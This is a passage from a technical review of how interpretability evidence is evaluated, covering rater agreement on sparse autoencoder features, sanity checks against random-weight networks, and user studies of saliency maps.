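If accuracy has a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across features (an assumption), and each reader takes four separate tests per feature, the expected correlation between readers is only 0.60. A correlation of 0.87 would require a standard deviation of about 38 points, which would mean that nearly every feature was either obvious or hopeless. The results on the 56 features don't look like that. Both readers probably saw the same tests, in which case the correlation partly reflects which snippets happened to be easy.

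The correlation also doesn't show that they read the features in the same way. One reader might think the bridge feature is about bridges and the other that it is about San Francisco, and both would pick the tax law snippet. Still, it helps that the task has a right answer. Two readers who shared a mistaken idea about a feature would often pick the wrong snippet, so their accuracy would fall even though they agreed. Paulo and Belrose therefore look for both high accuracy and high agreement before they call something interpretable.

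### Whether it makes sense, and what it does

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers for something closer to a full interpretation of a feature. The paper's software describes the text that activates a feature, the words that amplifying it makes more likely, and how the two are connected. One feature was active on text about tourism, and amplifying it made the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely.

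The two researchers, both experienced with sparse autoencoders, judged the same 40 features without seeing each other's answers or the software's scores. One of their tasks was to label the relation between each feature's input and output as *equivalent*, a *shift* or a *break*. A feature that responds to building materials and promotes words like "mortar" is an example of *equivalent*. A *shift* moves to a different but connected concept, as from tourism to Malibu. A feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" is an example of a *break*.

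The researchers chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features (70%, kappa 0.576). They agreed much more closely when they rated, from 1 to 5, how plausible the account of the connection was (rank correlation 0.865, weighted kappa 0.841). When Liu and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as a pass, the researchers agreed on 37 of the 40 features (kappa 0.826).

Experienced readers agreed well on whether an account was convincing, but only moderately on what the feature did. With 40 features, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the real gap could be much smaller. A gap in this direction is still worrying, because a convincing account can be false.

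The disagreement also affects conclusions about features in general. Liu and colleagues classified 215 features with a language model, checked the results themselves, and found that 70.7% were shifts or breaks. Confusing shifts with breaks would not change this figure, because it counts both, but if readers mostly confuse shifts with equivalents, another pair of readers could have reached a rather different one.

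The evidence from image networks is weaker still. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes an experiment in which people used feature visualisations to predict how covering part of an image would affect a unit. On individual trials their answers showed "systematic but fairly low agreement". In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five people named the image regions that had activated parts of a bird classifier. They recognised something in many of the images but differed somewhat in what they saw. The researchers had thought they might have to personalise explanations for each user if people disagreed seriously.

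Free descriptions are harder to compare than labels because different phrases, such as "suspension bridges" and "bridges with cables", can mean nearly the same thing. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people each wrote a sentence about every unit, and the researchers compared the sentences with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend having several people write explanations of features from the same examples.

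### Studies with no second opinion

Few of the studies that established sparse autoencoders checked whether raters agreed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) used a single rater, Adam Jermyn, who was also one of its authors. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. His rubric covered how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the feature's activations and effects. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

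A gap that large is unlikely to be due only to one rater's habits. The absolute scores are less reliable, because another rater might have been much stricter about what counts as a confident, specific explanation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind used more raters, but split the features between them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a design that decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, and seven judged 192 from another, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. They saw the features in random order without knowing which autoencoder they came from. (Because of a technical problem, they did know when they were rating features from one part of the second model.)

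Each rater judged features of both designs, so a strict rater would mark both down and the comparison would stay fair. But no two raters judged the same feature, so there is no way to calculate how much they agreed. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), by much the same team, used the same method for three designs. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for 405 ratings in all.

The missing agreement figure matters because both papers concluded that the designs were about equally interpretable. In the earlier study, the new design's features scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Unreliable raters tend to produce small differences like this. Suppose that 80% of one design's features are interpretable and 60% of another's, and that raters effectively toss a coin half the time. They would then accept 65% and 55%, a gap half the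 size of the real one. Without an agreement figure, readers can't tell how much unreliable ratings reduced the difference in either study.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together inspected 30 features from each autoencoder. Discussing a feature may well produce better labels, but it gives one opinion instead of two. They expected that they had sometimes been overconfident and had sometimes missed more abstract features. None of these four studies had two people judge the same feature independently.

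Using more raters doesn't show whether they agree if researchers report only the average score. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) gave random features an average of 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability, against 32.6 for random neurons. Those averages could come from workers who agreed closely or hardly at all. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators judge 30 features, mainly to check a language model that did the same job.

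### Why readers differ

Some disagreement comes from the way people see the explanation. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested this with 90 people and three ways of drawing a saliency map. A heatmap colours every pixel. A contour drawing has lines like those on a hiking map. A mask shows the parts above a cut-off and hides the rest. Each person saw only one kind. In each of 60 trials, they looked at nine versions of the same map, with different settings, and picked every version that captured the object in the photograph.

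The maps were deliberately imperfect. When a map spilled over the edges of the object, people accepted an average of 4.2 of the nine contour drawings and 3.9 of the heatmaps, but only 2.6 of the masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant accepted six heatmaps, while someone who saw the same map as masks accepted three. The person with the heatmaps could apparently ignore the dim areas around the bear, whereas the masks cut the bear in two, so both may have judged sensibly what they saw.

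In early trials, Zhao and colleagues showed people one version at a time. The responses varied a great deal and depended strongly on the order in which the versions appeared, so the researchers switched to showing nine at once. Outside a laboratory, people usually see one map at a time, as in the early trials.

Text highlights look simpler, since a darker word is supposed to be more important. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 people to use the colours in a highlighted sentence to rate how important a word had been to a model. Each person rated one word in each of 150 sentences from English reviews. The highlights were random, so the ratings could not reflect knowledge of a model.

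Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other things that should have been irrelevant also changed them. Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and highlights from a real model.

| What affected the rating | How | Studies (of 3) |
|---|---|---:|
| Word length | Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters in the first study | 3 |
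| Sentence length | Words in long sentences seemed less important | 2 |
| Order | Ratings rose as the session went on | 2 |
| Colour of the other words | A word seemed more important if it ranked high in its sentence | 2 |
| Sentiment | Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important | 1 |

Word position, word frequency, capital letters and grammatical role each affected readers' judgments in one study. Word length probably has an effect because longer words have larger coloured boxes. The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely which words they would have relied on themselves, and some said so in their comments.

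These distortions affect agreement differently. Presentation order lowers it, because each participant in the first study saw the sentences in a different order, and two people might rate the same word differently if one saw it late in the session. Word length affects everyone in roughly the same way, so it moves readers towards the same wrong answer. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length and that adjusting the colours reduced the effect of order. Switching to bar charts could therefore make readers more accurate without making them agree more.

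### Agreement on the wrong answer

The earlier arithmetic about agreement assumed that readers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the material misleads everyone in the same way in a share $s$ of cases, and that in the other cases each reader is independently right with probability $p$. For yes-or-no questions,

$$\text{agreement} = s + (1-s)\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right], \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-s)\,p$$

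If $s$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.95, the readers agree 93% of the time and are right 67% of the time. Readers with no shared illusions who agreed equally often would be right about 97% of the time, or wrong about 97% of the time. Kappa can't separate these cases either, because it is about 0.87 in both if half the answers are yes.

Feature dashboards are likely to lead different readers to the same mistakes. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning when people look only at the top examples, but several when they also look at weaker ones. They therefore had Jermyn judge examples from the whole range. The two authors who studied attention layers viewed each feature's top 20 examples, so a second pair using the same dashboards could have misread the same features.

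Shared training also raises agreement. The two labellers in the intruder study and the two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues were all familiar with sparse autoencoders, and specialists learn from each other what a good feature looks like. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the choice of annotators influenced its results, and that a random group would probably vary more.

Researchers can also train readers to agree. Detailed instructions usually raise agreement, and researchers often write them because agreement was low. But *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that instructions written for a particular team can make different research groups' labels diverge. Readers within each group then agree with one another, but each group is judging something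 slightly different.

Agreement between readers is better evidence when they would have made different mistakes. One way to do this is to give each reader a different random sample of text from a feature's whole range of activation. If both still write "the Golden Gate Bridge", their agreement is unlikely to be due to an unrepresentative sample. In practice, one of them would probably notice that the feature also activates on other San Francisco landmarks.

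Two readers could also look at different evidence, one seeing only the text that activates a feature and the other only the words it promotes. This is a harder test of agreement, but readers can disagree on it and both be right, as with the tourism feature, where one would write "tourism" and the other "holiday destinations".

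## What readers see when there is nothing to find

Two readers may agree about a network because they both see how it works, or because the same display misleads them both. An experimenter can separate these cases by removing the mechanism and leaving the rest of the display unchanged. If the readers still find what they found before, the mechanism can't have been the reason.

Medical researchers give some patients a placebo on the same principle. In interpretability, the placebo might be a heatmap from a network with random weights, or a page of examples for an arbitrary direction in a model. Suppose that a reader finds a display convincing with probability $c$ when the network has the mechanism in question, and with probability $r$ when it doesn't. A convincing display should then change the reader's odds that the mechanism exists as follows:

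$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{c}{r}$$

If $c$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.05, even odds become 18 to 1. If $r$ is 0.85, they become about 1.06 to 1, and the reader has learned almost nothing, even though the display looks just as good. A reader who has only inspected trained networks does not know $r$.

Controls are better at exposing wrong interpretations than at confirming right ones. If a pattern disappears when the mechanism is removed, the reader was responding to something the network learned, but may still have described it wrongly.

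### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting near the output and working down through 17 blocks until nothing learned remained. At each stage they made a new heatmap for the same photograph. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it got over 95% of them right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. A heatmap that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one can't explain how the properly trained one connects images to labels.

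Plain gradient maps changed in both tests, as they should. So did the maps from GradCAM, which scores regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced much the same map no matter how many layers had random weights.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, had mixed results. In their maps of a small bird, a junco, the bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of the network. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by a rank correlation that ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. When the correlation included these signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer would still see a bird and probably miss that the signs had become meaningless.

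The bird survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. Write $x$ for the pixels and $g$ for the gradient. The map is then roughly

$$E(x) = x \odot g$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Wherever a pixel is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the map is zero too, whatever $g$ is. A random $g$ therefore produces a speckled copy of the digit.

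Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image. The detector needs no training and uses no information about the network, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. The output looks like a convincing explanation because edges outline objects. A reader who expects the network to have relied on the bird sees an outlined bird and takes this as confirmation.

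A network with random weights can act as an edge detector itself. Take a network with one layer, which slides a 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the borders, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Across an even patch of sky, the values of $a$ are all the same, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge they differ, and the score changes. This is true of any filter, including a random one.

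Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using several measures of similarity, without testing readers. They showed that some maps contain little or no information about what a network learned, and made it plausible that readers wouldn't notice, but they didn't estimate $r$.

Later work questioned how to run the test and what passing it shows. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer's weights were randomized, much as Adebayo and colleagues had found when they kept the signs of the maps' values. So whether a method passes can depend on how the experimenter compares two maps.

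The choice of images also matters. When the image is a digit on a black background, a map has only the digit to highlight, so even a perfect method might produce similar maps for two very different networks. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that even an untrained network's architecture can capture something about images. A failure on simple pictures is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a failure on a cluttered photograph.

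Researchers can also design a method to pass the randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient-times-input so that the structure of the image largely disappears from the map when the weights are random. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the maps are right for a trained network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it treats a large change under randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. A program that turned the weights into random speckles would also pass. Gradients pass too, yet they produced Google PAIR's misleading maps of its colour-based classifier.

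### One neuron, several concepts

Language models allow a different control, in which readers inspect the same neuron with different text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with BERT, an earlier Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They fed it 624,712 sentences from four datasets and looked at those that most strongly activated particular neurons in its last layer.

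For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Each list would have given a reader a different, convincing label for the neuron.

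To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences from a dataset. The annotators knew which dataset they were reading but not how the researchers had picked the sentences. Two annotators judged each set and marked the sentences that shared a pattern.

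| The ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, with a ratio $c/r$ of 0.80/0.14, or nearly 6. The ratio is about 1 when they are compared with random directions. The patterns were also about as strong for neurons as for random directions, fitting an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. A pattern was therefore good evidence that the sentences were not a random sample, but no evidence that the neuron was a special unit with its own meaning. The annotators agreed on whether there was a pattern for 23 of the 25 neurons, but this agreement didn't show that the neurons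 were special either.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and similar sentences get similar numbers, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster, and each dataset has its own clusters. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in a country may share a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and the northernmost towns in another country will share something else. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

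A few odd sentences make the illusion worse. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But these outliers only partly explain the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

The annotators probably imagined some of the patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in the same set.

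The study is small, but it suggests that some of BERT's neurons have consistent meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within one dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words they tested. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9%, though that is still far more than chance would produce. A reader with one dataset will therefore mostly find meanings that don't hold across all four.

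### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to find better units than neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and, as a control, on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used only its descriptions to predict which examples had the right words marked.

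Heap and colleagues found that the scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Several standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations were also similar. The random networks scored well as long as each word kept the same code. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so they weren't simply meaningless.

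Features from untrained models often look meaningful to a reader. One feature of an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "trainers", whether the trainers were tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another, from a model with fresh random weights, was active on "Christian". Two of its top three snippets were about Hans Christian Andersen, but the automatic description mentioned religion.

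Such features are possible because a random network can pass on the structure of its input. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists which of many possible words or concepts are present, few of them at a time, and $D$ gives each one a direction. If one layer multiplies by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

After multiplication by a matrix, the same few items are still present, with new directions, and an autoencoder can find them. Real networks do more than multiply by matrices, but Heap and colleagues found similar behaviour in small nonlinear networks. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

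Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the networks. Let $\pi(v)$ be the share of a feature's activation, across its top examples, that falls on word $v$. Its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$$

A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over 20 words has an entropy of about 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features were active on many words while still fitting their descriptions. In random networks, entropy stayed low.

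The reader was a language model, so the study doesn't show whether a careful person would have done better. A person might notice that a feature responds to a single word, but that wouldn't rule out a trained network, because features of trained networks can look the same. One feature from the trained Pythia model was described as being about economic growth and progress, and the active words in all three of its top snippets included "Development".

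*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar comparison between trained and random versions of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Features from the trained network were much better for identifying known concepts, such as a person's profession, and for removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Their automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher. The random network did better on a test of whether changing the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. Some of the trained network's advantage came from the network rather than the autoencoder, because a simple classifier using the activations directly was right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the random one.

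Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a sharper test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, identical except for their random starting points, and checked which features recurred. About half of one autoencoder's features appeared in at least 95% of the others, and about a tenth appeared in at most 5%. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score highly.

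| Measure | Trained network compared with random one | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation scores | Similar or slightly higher | Heap and colleagues; *SAEBench* |
| Quality of reconstruction | Often similar | Heap and colleagues |
| Leaving other concepts alone | Lower | *SAEBench* |
| Identifying known concepts | Much higher | *SAEBench* |
| Spread over different words | Higher, especially in later layers | Heap and colleagues |
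| Reappearance after retraining | Much higher | Gerasimov and colleagues |

A feature's description gives a clue to whether the feature would reappear, which readers can't see from a dashboard. In the trained GPT-2, descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments much more often than those of stable features, and GPT-5 could tell the two apart from descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Readers could perhaps learn to do the same.

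Random networks don't always produce readable features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in a network's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. With random weights, two of three models yielded no features out of 175 that met the threshold, and the third yielded 11. An unsupervised search of the same networks found one candidate in 600 attempts, and it was active on an incoherent mixture of words that included "widely", "itched" and "installed". Part of the problem may therefore be that autoencoders are so good at extracting word-level structure from almost anything.

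Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the trained network and making parts of the autoencoder random. In their main comparison, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. Automatic interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to about 0.87. The researchers also inspected the best of these features themselves and found abstract concepts, such as words for kindness and good character. Even an experiment that changed features to edit the model's answers gave almost the same score as before (0.73 against 0.72). This should worry people who would rely on such experiments instead of inspection.

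However, features that stay "close to random" could still learn quite a lot. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with some meaningful direction. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A stricter control froze the weights that decide when each feature is active at random values, and then only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method, which seems right.

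### Synthetic images and ordinary ones

Feature visualisations have a different weakness, because they are not images the network would normally process. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks process these images the same way they process photographs. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

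One study compared a network's activations for visualisations and natural images, layer by layer. Two photographs of the same kind of object set the highest similarity to expect, and photographs of different kinds gave a baseline. The study found that the network processes visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, and concluded that visualisations don't explain how it processes natural images.

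That conclusion is a little strong, because a visualisation contains no background and usually activates its unit far more than any photograph does. We should therefore expect some difference even if the visualisation shows the right pattern. But people normally look at a visualisation to learn how the unit responds to photographs, and the result makes that inference much less safe. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it handles ordinary images. They still consider visualisations useful, but they proved that nobody can guarantee that visualisations are reliable without already knowing a lot about the network.

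### What the top examples leave out

The top examples on a dashboard tend to be the cleanest, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 snippets, of which the strongest 1,000 are about the bridge and the rest are about San Francisco in general. The top 200 will all be about the bridge, so a reader who asks to see 200 examples instead of 20 will become more confident in the wrong label.

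Random examples from the whole range solve this fairly cheaply. If a share $q$ of a feature's activations doesn't fit the label, the chance that $n$ random examples include at least one misfit is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 20 examples, this is 88% even if only a tenth of the activations don't fit.

Examples on which a feature is active can't show where it should have been active and wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses in a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets on which it was active, most of them top-activating examples, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it was active.

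Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23, because a feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would score that low only about once in 13,000 tries if the texts were independent.

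Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new texts were similar to the examples that had activated a feature. Human annotators, including at least one author, compared single texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. So people who saw the evidence on a typical dashboard could hardly tell which texts would fail to activate the feature.

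One known cause of low sensitivity is that a general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one activates, as when a feature for mathematics doesn't activate on text about algebra. This may be why sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. The true figures could be lower, since Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four-fifths of the features in the largest autoencoders, including the rare ones. This is a serious problem for safety because a feature whose top examples are all harmful requests might seem to detect them reliably and still miss half of them.

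### How far the signal of structure helps

People who trust inspection can reply that each of these failures concerns a particular display, and that a careful reader wouldn't have been misled by all of them. Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure already excludes patterns that could have come from the input, such as heatmaps that mirror the photograph.

This is a good reply for heatmaps, but a reader has to know which methods copy the image. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines that look as if they come from the network, and it took experiments with random weights to show how little they depend on it.

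The same rule excludes the "Christian" feature, since the common word was already in the text. Applied strictly, it would also exclude the bridge dashboard, where every snippet mentions the bridge. Defending either feature would require evidence beyond the wording of the snippets. There is some evidence for the bridge feature, which also responded to the bridge in several languages. A random network would not be expected to treat translations alike.

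The BERT result is harder to answer because the patterns were obvious and partly reflected real structure in the model, which does group similar sentences together. They could reasonably count as a discovery by Olah and Jermyn's test. The mistake was to attribute them to a particular neuron, and a more striking set of sentences from the same dataset would have made that mistake more tempting. Feature visualisations raise a similar problem. Their structure can come from the network, as Olah and Jermyn say of DeepDream pictures, without showing how the network processes ordinary photographs.

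The reply therefore supports the claim that there is something in the network to explain, but offers much less support for the label a reader gives it. It does not address poor sensitivity, because the texts that a feature misses never appear among its top examples.

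## Does inspection help people predict what the network does?

If a reader takes a label from a misleading page, that label should eventually lead them to expect something the network doesn't do. Researchers can check for this with forward simulation, the prediction task that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. It usually has four steps.

1. People study some inputs along with the network's answers and an explanation of each answer.
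2. They see a new input without the network's answer and predict what the answer was.
3. Researchers score the prediction against the network's actual answer.
4. Another group does the same without explanations, for comparison.

When people are asked to predict the network's answer for a new input, an explanation of that input might give the answer away. For example, if a heatmap were red whenever the network answered "wolf", people could predict that answer perfectly without learning how the network recognises wolves. Careful experimenters therefore show explanations only in the first step, before people make predictions. People can also predict an accurate network's answers by naming what is in the photograph, so experimenters include many photographs that the network gets wrong.

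### Saliency maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Each person predicted whether a network would report a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the people also saw saliency maps for these examples. The network's numerical scores were shown to half of those who saw the maps and half of those who didn't.

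People who had the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 percentage points. The numerical scores made no significant difference, and the maps didn't make people more confident.

Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that didn't contain one. The examples gave a clue to this, since the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12. People seem to have assumed that the network would report what they saw themselves. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct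 detections but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When asked what the network was sensitive to, people with maps named things that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. A map can't highlight lighting or contrast in the same way, so maps may lead readers to overlook these properties even when they matter.

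*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) studied when maps help. It recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with a different network. The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

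In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. While studying, six groups saw maps made by different methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw a kind of placebo, a map of what tends to catch the eye in an image, which software made without using the network. No group saw maps while predicting. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions.

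| Task | No maps | Placebo maps | Best maps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Maps helped a lot with the wolves, somewhat with the leaves and not at all with the foxes. GradCAM helped most with the wolves but had no significant effect with the leaves, while plain gradient maps did the reverse. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the placebo results are weak evidence for this, since the differences are mostly small and wrong explanations did better than none with the leaves.

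Their explanation for the foxes is that a map shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features of those parts it used. The same limit made Google PAIR's maps of its colour-based classifier misleading. Highlighted snow behind a wolf reveals the rule immediately, but a fox's highlighted ears could matter for their width, their shape or something else. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more similar. This is plausible, but with only three tasks the correlation could reflect some other difference between the fox task and the others. A standard measure of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help, and if anything the more faithful maps helped slightly less.

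Results from other laboratories are similarly mixed. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because a study could report different results for different conditions. Müller acknowledges that the counts are only a rough guide, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

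How much maps helped depended heavily on the task. Among tasks about the network, they helped most reliably with finding a bias. They also helped people learn how a network separates similar categories, but not why it confuses them. No study found that maps consistently helped people predict the network's answers. When people classified images themselves with the network's help, maps rarely made them more accurate on either everyday objects or medical scans. The main exception was training, where maps helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

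The effect of maps also depended on whether the network was right. In tasks about the network, maps mostly helped when its answer was wrong, perhaps because seeing them reminded people that the network can fail on images they find easy. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the network was right, and they sometimes led people to accept a wrong answer. In one study, doctors who saw maps diagnosed disease in some images that showed none.

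User studies are slow, so it would be convenient to choose saliency maps by asking people which ones they like or by scoring them with a formula. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these methods agree with how well people perform using the maps. Each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology saw one kind of map, made by GradCAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, which alters parts of an image and records how the output changes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw maps for three photographs of one class, such as a breed of dog. They estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, then predicted whether it would be right on six more photographs.

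| | GradCAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it came first (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The three kinds of evaluation disagreed. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the maps. People performed best with GradCAM, although its lead over guided backpropagation on single photographs could be due to chance. The mathematical measures of properties such as faithfulness and simplicity favoured guided backpropagation. But guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so a good score on these measures doesn't show that a map reflects what the network learned.

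Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated the network's accuracy better when they saw maps that scored better on each measure. The relation was often the opposite of what the researchers expected. It matched their expectations for only a few measures, including the share of the highlighting that fell on the object. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, however, that share doesn't measure faithfulness.

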